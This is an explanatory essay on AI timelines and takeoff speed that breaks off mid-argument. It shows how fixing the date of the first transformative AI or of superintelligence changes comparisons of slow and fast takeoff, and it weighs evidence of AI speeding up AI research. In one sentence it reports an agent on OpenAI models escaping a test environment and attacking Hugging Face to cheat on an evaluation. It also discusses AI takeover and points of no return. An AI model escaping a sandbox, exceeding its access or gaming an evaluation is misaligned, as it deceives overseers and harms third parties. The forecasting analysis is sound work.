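# AI timelines and takeoff speed: what a fair comparison of slow and fast takeoff holds fixed

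## When advanced AI arrives and how fast it then improves

In forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence, a timeline is the date when AI reaches a named milestone, or the number of years until then. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from changing the world on a large scale to outperforming the best humans at nearly everything, and takeoff speed is how quickly AI gets through that period. Both matter for AI safety and policy work because they affect how long people have to prepare. They are easy to confuse, since "AI is moving fast" can mean that powerful systems will exist soon or that they will improve quickly once they exist. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, makes the same distinction, using "timelines" for when transformative AI arrives and "takeoff speeds" for what happens afterwards.

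### Two dates and the interval between them

A takeoff starts with the first transformative AI, meaning the first AI that changes the world, or AI research itself, on a large scale. Call its date T1. The takeoff ends with superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, at a date T2. Both dates count in years from now. The takeoff duration D is the time between them:

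D = T2 − T1, or equivalently T2 = T1 + D.

A slow takeoff has a long D. Some authors prefer "gradual" and "sudden" to "slow" and "fast" because "slow" can sound like "late".

The date of superintelligence is the date of the first transformative AI plus the length of the takeoff, so any two of these determine the third. A forecaster who expects the first transformative AI in five years and a three-year takeoff is also predicting superintelligence in eight years, even if she doesn't say so. If she gives only the takeoff length, she hasn't dated either event, since a three-year takeoff could begin next year or in 2090.

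Many forecasts give just one of the three. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers than have the world's best human team without AI, so the date falls near the beginning of a takeoff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a date for the end, reporting that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The gap between the two dates is not anyone's estimate of D, because they come from people with different pictures of how AI will develop.

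### Early or late, slow or fast

All four combinations of date and speed are coherent, and some have well-known defenders. Lifland and his co-authors hold the early and fast view. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who argued for a slow takeoff for years, now holds it too. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months.

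The most common view among people who are relaxed about AI may be that artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do virtually all the cognitive work a human can) will arrive early but takeoff will be slow. Ajeya Cotra, in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), suspects that many of them expect AGI within a few years and a transformed world only long after that. She thinks this explains much of the remaining disagreement about risk, now that even sceptics have short timelines to AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, also warns against inferring a sudden takeoff from an early arrival date.

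Takeoff could be late and fast if AI research lacked one key insight while everything else was ready. The insight might take decades to find, and could then carry AI well past human level in a short time. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), lists this among his reasons for thinking that progress might suddenly become easy. One participant in the group's discussion found it conceivable but pointed out that large projects seldom depend on a single last piece. A late and slow takeoff requires only that every step be hard, both before and after the first transformative AI.

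Coherent combinations of arrival date and takeoff speed need not be equally likely. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, modelled AI progress as growth in "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. In his model, early AGI tends to go with fast takeoff. If AGI is easy to build, it requires little more effective compute than today's systems, so the gap between somewhat weaker AI and AGI, which can be no larger, must also be small. Developers would also cross that gap quickly, since they could still raise the share of the world's AI chips that they devote to the largest training run. This is a tendency across possible worlds, so knowing T1 is not enough to infer D in a particular one.

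### Three ways to measure a takeoff

Bostrom measures takeoff as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. He calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Most current forecasts fall into his moderate class, including many that the forecasters themselves would call fast. Because he starts measuring at human-level AI, anything AI does to the world before then happens before takeoff begins.

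In 2018, Christiano proposed a test that uses world output and doesn't depend on defining human-level AI. Takeoff is slow if the world economy completes a doubling within four years before the first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. At the recent rate of about 3%, doubling takes about 24 years. The test is based on the idea that very powerful AI should have visible effects before incredibly powerful AI exists, which is why Christiano associates slow takeoff with earlier impact.

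In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, AI Impacts applied Christiano's four-to-one rule to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC and found one clear exception and one probable one. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as four thousand. Something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution counts as slow under this rule. The ancient figures are very rough, but a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would have at most two precedents, both prehistoric or nearly so.

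Christiano's test classifies a takeoff as slow or fast but doesn't give its length in years. To measure that length from economic data, one has to choose two growth rates as milestones. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson uses the time from 5% annual growth to 20%. He calls this a measure of impact takeoff, the speed at which AI's effects on the world increase, which he distinguishes from capabilities takeoff, the speed at which AI itself improves.

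Davidson's main measure of how fast capabilities improve is the time from 20%-AI to 100%-AI. 20%-AI could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, and 100%-AI could readily automate all of them, with tasks weighted by what people earned from doing them in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary adjustments within a year, whether or not they have done so. Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. He thinks 5% would be too low, because a single success such as automated driving might reach it, and 50% too high, because AI might already be transforming the world by then.

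AI's impact could grow more slowly or more quickly than its capabilities. Regulation or safety concerns might keep very capable AI out of most industries for decades, so that a fast takeoff in capabilities is followed by a slow takeoff in impact. Or businesses might adopt advanced AI with much less delay than they adopted earlier, clumsier systems, and impact would rise faster than capabilities. Physical bottlenecks could also limit impact. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour would raise world output only about fourfold if the stock of machines and buildings and the level of technology stayed the same. He thinks impact is probably more important than capabilities, but that capabilities are easier to forecast.

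Economic output can also give a misleading picture of a perfectly smooth capabilities takeoff. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* explains that AI may be too small a part of the economy to show up in the totals until it is close to the transformative level. In an invented example, the AI sector starts at one ten-thousandth the size of the rest of the economy and grows smoothly, quadrupling every year, while everything else grows at 3%. World output barely departs from its old path for five years. A little over a year later, the AI sector is about half the size of the rest, and the first one-year doubling of world output begins. World output has grown by only about two-thirds in the four years before that, so this steady climb of more than six years counts as a fast takeoff by Christiano's test.

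Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, rejects GDP as a measure of both timelines and takeoff speed. He argues for focusing on the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. New capabilities raise growth only after companies have designed products, built factories and won markets. Seizing political or military power, or merely persuading officials to ignore the people who are worried, could take less time. He points to the European empires, which ruled most of the Americas by 1700, well before world growth picked up in the nineteenth century. Critics answered that growth in Europe was already unusually fast by then. His main point still stands, because the capabilities that speed up the economy may not be the ones that endanger human control, or may take effect after a different delay.

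Recent models often define takeoff by milestones in AI research rather than by GDP. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), takeoff begins with the Automated Coder, ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, and takes 18 months at full speed. The Automated Coder milestone comes from the AI Futures Project. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it.

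The same beliefs about the future can produce very different values of D, depending on the choice of milestones. Davidson's central guess in 2023 was three years from 20%-AI to 100%-AI, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than twenty years. He guessed five years for the tasks in software and hardware research alone, since AI would probably reach the 20% mark there sooner. He expected less than a year from AGI to superintelligence, which is close to Bostrom's interval. A reader who compared his "five years" with someone else's "one year" might mistake a difference in milestones for a disagreement about takeoff speed. A fair comparison of slow and fast takeoff therefore uses the same T1 and T2 milestones on both sides.

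### Preparation before and during takeoff

Preparation time is the number of years available for safety work and social adaptation. Up to superintelligence, it equals T1 + D, which is T2. But people could use the same total quite differently depending on how it is divided. Twelve years might consist of eleven fairly ordinary years and one of upheaval, or of one ordinary year and eleven in which AI is already remaking the economy.

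Before T1, safety researchers have to reason about systems that do not yet exist. During takeoff, they can experiment on AI that resembles dangerous AI but is not yet dangerous, and Davidson expects this work to be especially valuable. He also expects a longer takeoff to bring more warning signs and more attention to them. CeSIA gives the example of users finding a way around a language model's safeguards. Today, developers can fix the flaw in the next version, but this requires enough time between versions.

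Years before takeoff also have advantages. Bostrom thought that in a takeoff of months or years, people could use existing institutions and security systems but would have no time to build new ones. On that view, a treaty or a trained inspectorate has to be in place by T1 to help at all. In a takeoff lasting decades, he expected better solutions to appear along the way and make most of the earlier preparations obsolete. The value of a year during takeoff relative to a year before it therefore depends on the kind of work and on how long takeoff lasts. Adding the years before and during takeoff together at the outset would assume a relative value without arguing for it.

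Counting all the time up to T2 may also overstate how long there is to prepare. Kokotajlo's point of no return may come earlier, and Davidson thinks that 100%-AI, which he places before superintelligence, could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it tried. If so, the last part of D may be useless for preparation, however long it is.

### A numerical example

Suppose that the first transformative AI arrives ten years from now and that superintelligence follows two years later:

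T1 = 10, D = 2, T2 = 12.

In this fast takeoff, people have ten years to prepare before it starts and two more while it is under way. The figures are round to keep the arithmetic simple. As a forecast, a start ten years away would be very late by the standards of Lifland and his colleagues.

A slow takeoff with D = 4 lasts twice as long as the fast one. It is slow only by comparison, since Bostrom would class both as moderate. Doubling D adds two years to the gap between the milestones, but T2 = T1 + 4 holds for any starting date, so we have to set the slow takeoff's dates before we can tell whether it leaves more time to prepare. It could start in year 10 like the fast one, finish in year 12 like the fast one, or differ on both dates.

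## Holding fixed the date of the first transformative AI

The most familiar comparison starts both takeoffs on the same day. With T1 = 10 in each case, the two-year takeoff reaches superintelligence in year 12 and the four-year takeoff reaches it in year 14:

Fast: T2 = 10 + 2 = 12

Slow: T2 = 10 + 4 = 14

People have ten years before takeoff in both cases, and the slow takeoff gives them two extra years once it is under way. Because neither period gets shorter, nobody has to decide how much a year during takeoff is worth relative to a year before it. As long as T1 is fixed, each year added to D delays T2 by a year.

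Total preparation time rises by only a sixth, from 12 years to 14, but the time during takeoff doubles. Someone who expects most of the useful safety work to happen during takeoff will therefore see a much bigger gain than someone who values all years equally.

The gain can be smaller if people lose control before superintelligence arrives. If Kokotajlo's point of no return comes halfway through takeoff, the fast case has one useful year after T1 and the slow case has two, so slowness adds one year instead of two. If the point of no return always comes one year before superintelligence, the fast case has one useful year and the slow case has three, so slowness still adds two. Slowness would add nothing only if people lost control equally soon after T1 in both cases, for instance because the first transformative AI could already take over.

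This calculation is the basis for the common view that a slow takeoff gives people more time. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that whatever slows the takeoff does not change when it starts, which is true of only some causes.

### Cotra's comparison from mid-2028

Cotra's 2026 post on takeoff speeds, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, makes this comparison. She measures takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. Her unit is a year of progress at the average pace of the last 20 years, when humans did all the research. She supposes that in mid-2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields, and graphs how many of these units of progress each calendar year would bring.

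On the fast view, AI that fully automates AI research improves itself until it is vastly superhuman, within months. Physical technology hardly speeds up in the meantime, because the improvement is all in software. Then, within months or even days, the new AI creates technologies that would have taken humans centuries. On the slow view, AI also improves AI, but this feedback loop can't run at full strength until machines have automated physical work as well, including chip production. Technology speeds up more gradually, and some of the speed-up is visible before mid-2028. Even so, the world becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the risks expect neither, and instead think automated science might make research modestly faster or merely keep it from stagnating.

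Cotra's fast and slow takeoffs both start from automated science in mid-2028, so they differ only in what happens afterwards. She thinks that difference matters a great deal. She would welcome slower progress if it gave people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before they had to deal with the technology of 2200.

She acknowledges in a footnote that she fixed the 2028 date for the sake of illustration. In reality, she writes, people who expect a slower takeoff should probably also expect a later first milestone. In the numerical example, the slow takeoff might then start in year 11 instead of year 10:

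T1 = 11, D = 4, T2 = 15.

The slow case now has one more year before takeoff than the fast case and two more during it, so the difference between them grows from two years to three. If Cotra is right, fixing T1 understates how much time a slow takeoff gives. She doesn't argue for the "probably" in the footnote. One possible reason is that whatever makes research hard after the milestone also makes it hard now. If slower takeoffs tended to start earlier, the difference would shrink.

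A second qualification in the same footnote is that a slow takeoff leaves more room for AI to speed up research before fully automating it. So the years before T1 may differ between the two cases, even when the number of years is the same. In the slow case, the last few would already include a good deal of partial automation, which people could learn from.

### Which AI counts as the first

A forecaster can lengthen a takeoff without changing anything about the future, simply by picking a weaker AI as its start. Take the fast case, in which superintelligence arrives in year 12. Suppose a company builds a less capable system in year 8 and calls it AGI. Counted from that system, the takeoff lasts four years:

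T1 = 8, D = 4, T2 = 12.

This is still the fast case. Superintelligence arrives on the same date as before, so nobody has gained any time. Adding the four-year duration from the weaker definition to the year-10 start from the stronger one would wrongly give T2 = 14 and count two years of preparation that don't exist.

Cotra thinks something like this happens in real debates. In Planned Obsolescence, she argues that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to mean a milder kind of AGI. Counting from this milder AGI exaggerates how long they think takeoff will last. Some people who seem to expect a very early start and a very slow takeoff may expect superintelligence at roughly the same time as people who expect a later start and a faster takeoff.

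In a January 2026 post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra discusses a claim by Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Cotra disagreed with Ball, partly because the model couldn't run a vending machine at a profit, but she didn't think the word was worth much argument. Her proposed milestone was a population of AIs, with the chips, power plants and robots they need, that could keep copying itself indefinitely even if every human died. She thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

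The choice between Ball's milestone and Cotra's could change D greatly. If takeoff began with Opus 4.5, it is already under way and could last many years. If it begins with a self-sufficient population, it may be very short, since Cotra expects such AIs to train much more capable successors quickly. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, also recommends replacing "AGI" with more specific milestones, such as fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as humans, and self-sufficient AI. Each could serve as T1, and there is no reason to expect them all in the same year.

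Davidson's 2023 forecasts show how much the choice matters even when one person makes both estimates with the same model. He gave separate probabilities for two takeoffs, one measured across all cognitive tasks in the economy and the other across AI research tasks alone. Each starts when AI can do 20% of the tasks and ends when it can do all of them.

| Takeoff takes less than | All cognitive tasks in the economy | AI research tasks only |
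|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about 25% | about 10% |
| 3 years | about 50% | about 30% |
| 10 years | about 80% | about 70% |

The takeoff in AI research looks slower because Davidson expected AI to reach the 20% mark there first. By the time AI could do 20% of all cognitive tasks, progress would already be fast, and counting from 20% of AI research includes the slower years before that. He called these probabilities far from robust, but this explanation of the gap between the columns doesn't depend on the exact figures.

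His central guesses are that takeoff lasts three years in the economy and five in AI research. Suppose AI can readily do 20% of economic tasks in year 10 and all of them in year 13. Those tasks include AI research, so AI must be able to do all of AI research by year 13. In this same scenario, the five-year takeoff in AI research therefore starts by year 8, at least two years before the takeoff in the economy.

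### When the start is already in the past

T1 is certain to stay fixed only once AI has passed the first milestone. After that, a treaty or an engineering obstacle can affect only how long the rest of takeoff lasts, so the calculation with a fixed T1 is the right one and no longer a simplification.

A slow takeoff also matters more, relative to the time left, once takeoff is under way. Suppose it began a year ago, so that T1 = −1. A two-year takeoff then has one year left and a four-year takeoff has three. The two-year difference now triples the remaining time, whereas it added only a sixth when takeoff was still years away. All of the remaining time falls during takeoff, so any work that people needed to finish beforehand and didn't is already late.

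Whether the world is in this situation depends on the milestone and the evidence. People have disagreed about both since at least June 2025.

### Whether takeoff has begun

That month Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was past the event horizon and that "the takeoff has started". In 2023 he had called an early start and a slow takeoff the safest combination. His evidence that takeoff had started was mostly about research. Scientists were telling OpenAI that AI made them two or three times more productive, and existing tools were helping to build better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but granted that it was not the same as an AI rewriting its own code without human help. Fortune (2025) reported heated debate over the claim on social media.

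Altman expected the change to feel gradual, with each new wonder soon becoming routine, and he gave no date for superintelligence. If we nevertheless take June 2025 as the date of the first transformative AI (T1), a two-year takeoff would end in June 2027 and a four-year takeoff in June 2029. In December 2026, people would have six months left before the end of the faster takeoff, or two and a half years before the end of the slower one.

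In July 2026 Sam Altman went further and told a podcast that we are now "in the singularity". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Elon Musk agreed. A week earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, wasn't persuaded, because the models were still pursuing a task that humans had given them and OpenAI could still shut them down. He said he wouldn't call it the singularity until AI set its own goals and sustained itself. These are good reasons to think that people have not lost control, but they don't count against a takeoff having started. If we used Jackson's standard to date the first milestone, it would come near the point of no return, with little time left in the takeoff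 to prepare.

Another reason for doubt is that world output has shown none of the fast doublings in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, as one commenter pointed out under a short post by Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher. AI has had no discernible effect on world GDP. The commenter argued that takeoff in this sense hasn't started, so we have seen little evidence about whether it will be slow. Another commenter replied that people used to equate takeoff with the time between AGI and superintelligence because they expected AI to improve evenly. Instead, systems that fall short of AGI can do things most people would once have thought required it, and they are already speeding up programming and mathematics. On this view, takeoff has begun, though not in the way the old models predicted.

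The doubter reasonably replied that Christiano expected weaker AI to transform the world first, which clearly hasn't happened yet, so anyone who thinks takeoff is under way should conclude that it is fast in Christiano's sense. That follows if superintelligence is close, because the economy would not have time to double over four years first. But a takeoff that began in 2025 and lasted fifteen years could still pass Christiano's test for slowness, so an early start alone doesn't imply a fast takeoff.

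### The evidence from Anthropic

The best evidence that takeoff has begun comes from inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's researchers interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research. They found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

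The factor of two is uncertain. Lorica gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and a lower estimate of 1.4 when the data include models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative, so the public can't check the main argument.

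Anthropic has a threshold that comes close to the definition of T1 as AI that changes AI research on a large scale. Its safety policy says AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when two conditions hold. First, capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Second, AI's own work, rather than more computing power, is a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

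Anthropic's earlier statements also put the speed-up of its research from AI close to a factor of two. In August it said publicly that the speed-up was significant but had not yet reached two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less definite in the private version of the same document, where it called a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but that those models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold. On definitions like these, the remaining disagreement about T1 is months, much less than the two years between the fast and slow takeoffs in the numerical example.

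Other measures of AI's role at Anthropic give much larger numbers. The Decoder reports that in the second quarter of 2026, the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into its products and systems. More code isn't the same as more research, but Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from the eightfold increase that coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher could achieve. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

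Cotra works in the opposite direction, from the speed of progress to the speed of the researchers. Capabilities improve through more computing power and better algorithms. If algorithms normally supply half of the growth, and total growth doubles while computing power grows at its old pace, algorithmic progress must triple, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the original total growth rate. If algorithms normally supply two-thirds, algorithmic progress must be 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three times.

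Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In the simple model Cotra uses, labour and experiments matter equally, so progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labour:

speed-up in algorithms = √(speed-up in labour).

Doubling the pace then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so she estimates that Anthropic's researchers now need a speed-up of about ten to maintain the new pace. Staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve. The effect on labour may therefore be tenfold while the effect on capabilities at the same company is twofold, and someone who dates takeoff by labour will put its start earlier than someone who dates it by capabilities.

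Davidson's scale offers another check. He guessed in 2023 that AI able to do 20% of the cognitive work in AI research would make that research about 1.3 times as fast, and that 40% would make it about 1.8 times as fast. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it has raised the pace from 1 to about 1.8, which would put Anthropic near 40%, well past the 20% at which his takeoff in AI research starts. An overall speed-up of 1.1, at the bottom of METR's range, would put Anthropic below 20%. The conversion is crude, and it doesn't show whether AI can readily do 20% of the tasks in the wider economy.

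### Evidence that the start is further off

The case for a takeoff already in progress rests heavily on tasks with clear answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, measures how long a task can be, in skilled human working time, before a model fails more often than it succeeds. On tasks with automatically checkable results, models are still improving exponentially. In METR's original data, the length doubled every four months. But models did worse on work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to test is a large part of research, so this weakness could keep humans involved for some time.

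Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. By his comparison, the tasks that models complete 80% of the time are 33 times as long in estimates based on METR's measure as in OpenAI's data on its internal use of AI, and 41 times as long as in Google's. He says the gap is widening. This is a strong objection to predicting the date of superintelligence from the benchmark trend, and so to a very short D, but a weaker one to an early T1, because AI that can't finish long projects may still speed up the people who run them.

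Earlier in 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress much (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). METR's findings now count against that view. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that in November Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data on its own research and projected that Claude would lead that research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

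The figures from Anthropic make it likely that the company's AI research has passed a reasonable first milestone, but the world economy has passed none. If we date T1 from the change in AI research, it falls in 2026 or a little earlier, and each year of delay from slower progress after that adds a year of preparation time. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence less than a year away. A four-year takeoff that began in October 2026 would instead last until October 2030. If we date T1 from automated science or faster economic growth, it is still in the future, and events could still change it.

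## Holding fixed the date of superintelligence

While the first transformative AI is still in the future, a slow takeoff and a fast one can start on different dates. Suppose that they end on the same date instead, with superintelligence in year 12 in both cases. Each starting date then follows from T1 = T2 − D:

Fast: T1 = 12 − 2 = 10

Slow: T1 = 12 − 4 = 8

Superintelligence arrives in twelve years in both scenarios. In the slow takeoff, the first transformative AI arrives after eight years instead of ten, which cuts the time before takeoff by a fifth and doubles the length of the takeoff from two years to four.

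Each year added to D now makes the start a year earlier. A twelve-year takeoff would have to start today, and a fifteen-year takeoff would have started three years ago. Anyone who expects superintelligence soon and a slow takeoff must therefore think takeoff will start very soon or already has. Patel forecasts superintelligence by 2030. If it arrives at the end of that year, about four years from now, a two-year takeoff would start at the end of 2028, and a four-year takeoff would be starting about now. A ten-year takeoff would have started in late 2020, some months after OpenAI released GPT-3.

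### Why Christiano lined up the ends

If T2, the date of superintelligence, stays the same, AI matters earlier in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. Christiano (2018) made this argument in *Takeoff speeds*, under the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress". He thought the two sides largely agreed about what would happen once superintelligent AI existed, but disagreed about what would happen before. He expected weaker AI to transform the world first, so to him a slow takeoff meant AI having "a larger impact on the world, sooner".

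His graph shows AI's impact over time as two curves. The fast curve stays low and then shoots up. The slow curve begins to rise earlier and climbs steadily, so it stays above the fast curve until they meet at the top. In year 9 of the numerical example, the slow takeoff has been under way for a year and the fast one has not begun. In year 11, the slow takeoff has been under way for three years and the fast one for one year.

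Christiano lined the curves up at superintelligence partly because it was the common ground, and partly because he reasons backwards from it. He imagines an incredibly powerful AI and asks what existed shortly before. A slightly worse AI is easier to build, so somebody will probably have built one earlier. It would be nearly as useful, and would raise economic growth and military strength nearly as much. The world must then have been changing before the more powerful system arrived.

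He made the same argument about money. If it is worth raising a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier for an AI that could merely transform it, because the developer would have had six months of enormous profits. He thinks self-improvement follows the same pattern, because AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it.

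Christiano's doubling test also works backward from the end. If the first one-year doubling of world output begins in year 12, the takeoff counts as slow only if a four-year doubling began by year 8.

Christiano wanted to work out what kind of world safety plans should be designed for. He imagined superintelligence arriving when everything was already going crazy. He thought other people imagined a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive advantage. The calendar date hardly matters to that contrast, so he could give both curves the same date for superintelligence. But his argument is only about the order of events, not when they happen.

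### Yudkowsky's objection

In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects a sudden takeoff, went through Christiano's essay and then debated it with him. In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky calls the "sooner" phrasing disingenuous. He says people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI to have a large impact at a later calendar date, and earlier only relative to when superintelligence comes within reach. That date depends on what one believes about "cognitive scaling", roughly how much more capable a mind becomes as its developers improve or enlarge it.

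Yudkowsky believes that a small change in design can produce a huge range of new abilities. His main evidence is the step from chimpanzees to humans, which took few new genes and had an enormous effect. Once developers have a working mind of the right kind, he says, they could make it a hundred times larger by adding a hundred times as many chips. They wouldn't need to automate the economy first, so superintelligence could become achievable while AI was still a fairly minor industry. Someone who thinks each improvement brings only a modest gain will expect superintelligence only after many improvements have added up. The two will disagree about T2 as well as D. If a graph uses the same T2 for both, at least one of them is shown with a date he doesn't believe in.

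In the graph that Yudkowsky considers correct, the slow curve starts a little before the fast one peaks and reaches its own peak later. He gives no dates, but the slow takeoff that illustrated Cotra's footnote, from year 11 to year 15, fits this description. It starts a year before the fast takeoff ends and finishes three years after it. People get one more year before takeoff than in the fast case, whereas in Christiano's graph, where the slow takeoff also lasts four years, they get two fewer.

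Christiano's "sooner" is true for a short while even in Yudkowsky's graph. The fast takeoff Yudkowsky expected would last much less than two years. He thought the world economy would keep growing at about 5% a year until everybody suddenly died. His fast curve would therefore stay flat until almost year 12, and a slow curve that began to rise in year 11 would be above it for about a year. The slow case would thus bring AI's first large effects sooner, even though superintelligence would come later.

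Yudkowsky also argues that a slightly worse AI could come first without transforming the world first. The builders of the first nuclear reactor had an almost critical version an hour before they had a working one, and the earlier version produced hardly any power. In a chain reaction, a tiny change to the machine that raises the multiplication factor from 0.999 to 1.001 hugely increases its output. If AI resembles this, the weaker system might precede the stronger by days and have little impact of its own. Christiano's order of events would still be correct, but his two curves would almost coincide.

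### Christiano's nearest reply

Christiano didn't address the point about the graph when he and Yudkowsky talked. In his comments on the LessWrong version, *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"*, he mostly pressed Yudkowsky to bet on events in the next few years, because he thought such different views should lead to different forecasts.

Yudkowsky and Christiano came closest to discussing dates when Yudkowsky asked whether the prediction would change if all hell broke loose in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano answered that he would have been wrong if this meant a Dyson sphere, a structure built around a star to capture its energy, rather than things just feeling crazy. By "crazy" he meant things like Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, with chip manufacturing growing massively. Yudkowsky asked why 2025 would be a problem, since the economy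 could start its four-year doubling then and complete it by 2029. Christiano replied that some important assumptions behind the prediction would have failed.

Christiano, too, treated a very early end as evidence against a slow takeoff, because the economic boom he expected had not yet begun in 2021 and would need to run for several years before superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky, in turn, would accept that 10% annual economic growth from widespread AI looked like the beginning of Christiano's story, partly because timelines would have turned out to be long enough for it. Both men therefore associated slow takeoff with later dates, as in Davidson's model. This supports Yudkowsky's graph as a picture of what people believed, but it doesn't prove that a slow takeoff has to be late.

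Another of Christiano's arguments implies the opposite, that gradual progress would bring T2 forward. He said that if the final system could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, then a system built years earlier could have done so in a month, so the earlier system would have taken off instead. A graph in which both curves end on the same date can't show this effect either.

### What each graph is good for

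Christiano's graph is useful for asking what the world will look like in year 9 if superintelligence arrives in year 12. One person can ask this about both slow and fast takeoff without settling whose beliefs about scaling are right. She can then check her answers against what happens. If AI has had no large effects by year 9, a four-year takeoff can no longer end in year 12, so she has to give up either the slow takeoff or the date.

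We need each man's own dates to find out how much time people would have if Christiano were right and how much if Yudkowsky were right, so Yudkowsky's graph is better for this. Its weakness is that he describes only what was "usually" true of people who expected slow takeoffs in 2021, and that tendency could change. For instance, a fifteen-year takeoff that began in 2025 would fit neither graph.

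Yudkowsky is right that "sooner" is misleading. It could mean that AI transforms the world before superintelligence arrives, or that it does so earlier than it would in a fast takeoff. Christiano's argument supports only the first meaning. "Disingenuous" still seems too harsh, because Christiano's main point holds. With either set of dates, superintelligence in the slow case arrives after four years of upheaval.

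### A shorter wait and a longer warning

With T2 fixed, a slow takeoff can look like a loss of warning time. People who want to be ready when AI starts to transform the world have eight years to prepare instead of ten. If a government began a ten-year programme to train AI inspectors today, a slow takeoff would start two years before the programme ended.

However, a slow takeoff gives people more warning of superintelligence itself. Most of the signs that it is coming would appear during takeoff, when anybody can see what AI is doing, so people would have four years of those signs instead of two. But they would lose two years in which AI had not yet changed the world on a large scale. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* describes a slow takeoff in which everything is already very strange before there is any real danger of extinction. It concludes that slow takeoff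 seems more likely to end well, but is not unambiguously safer.

Whether the exchange is worth making depends on the value of a year during takeoff, which nobody had to estimate when T1 was fixed. Let one year during takeoff be worth k years before it. If people can prepare right up to superintelligence, the fast case gives them 10 + 2k and the slow case gives them 8 + 4k. The slow case is better whenever k is greater than 1. The answer changes if people lose control earlier:

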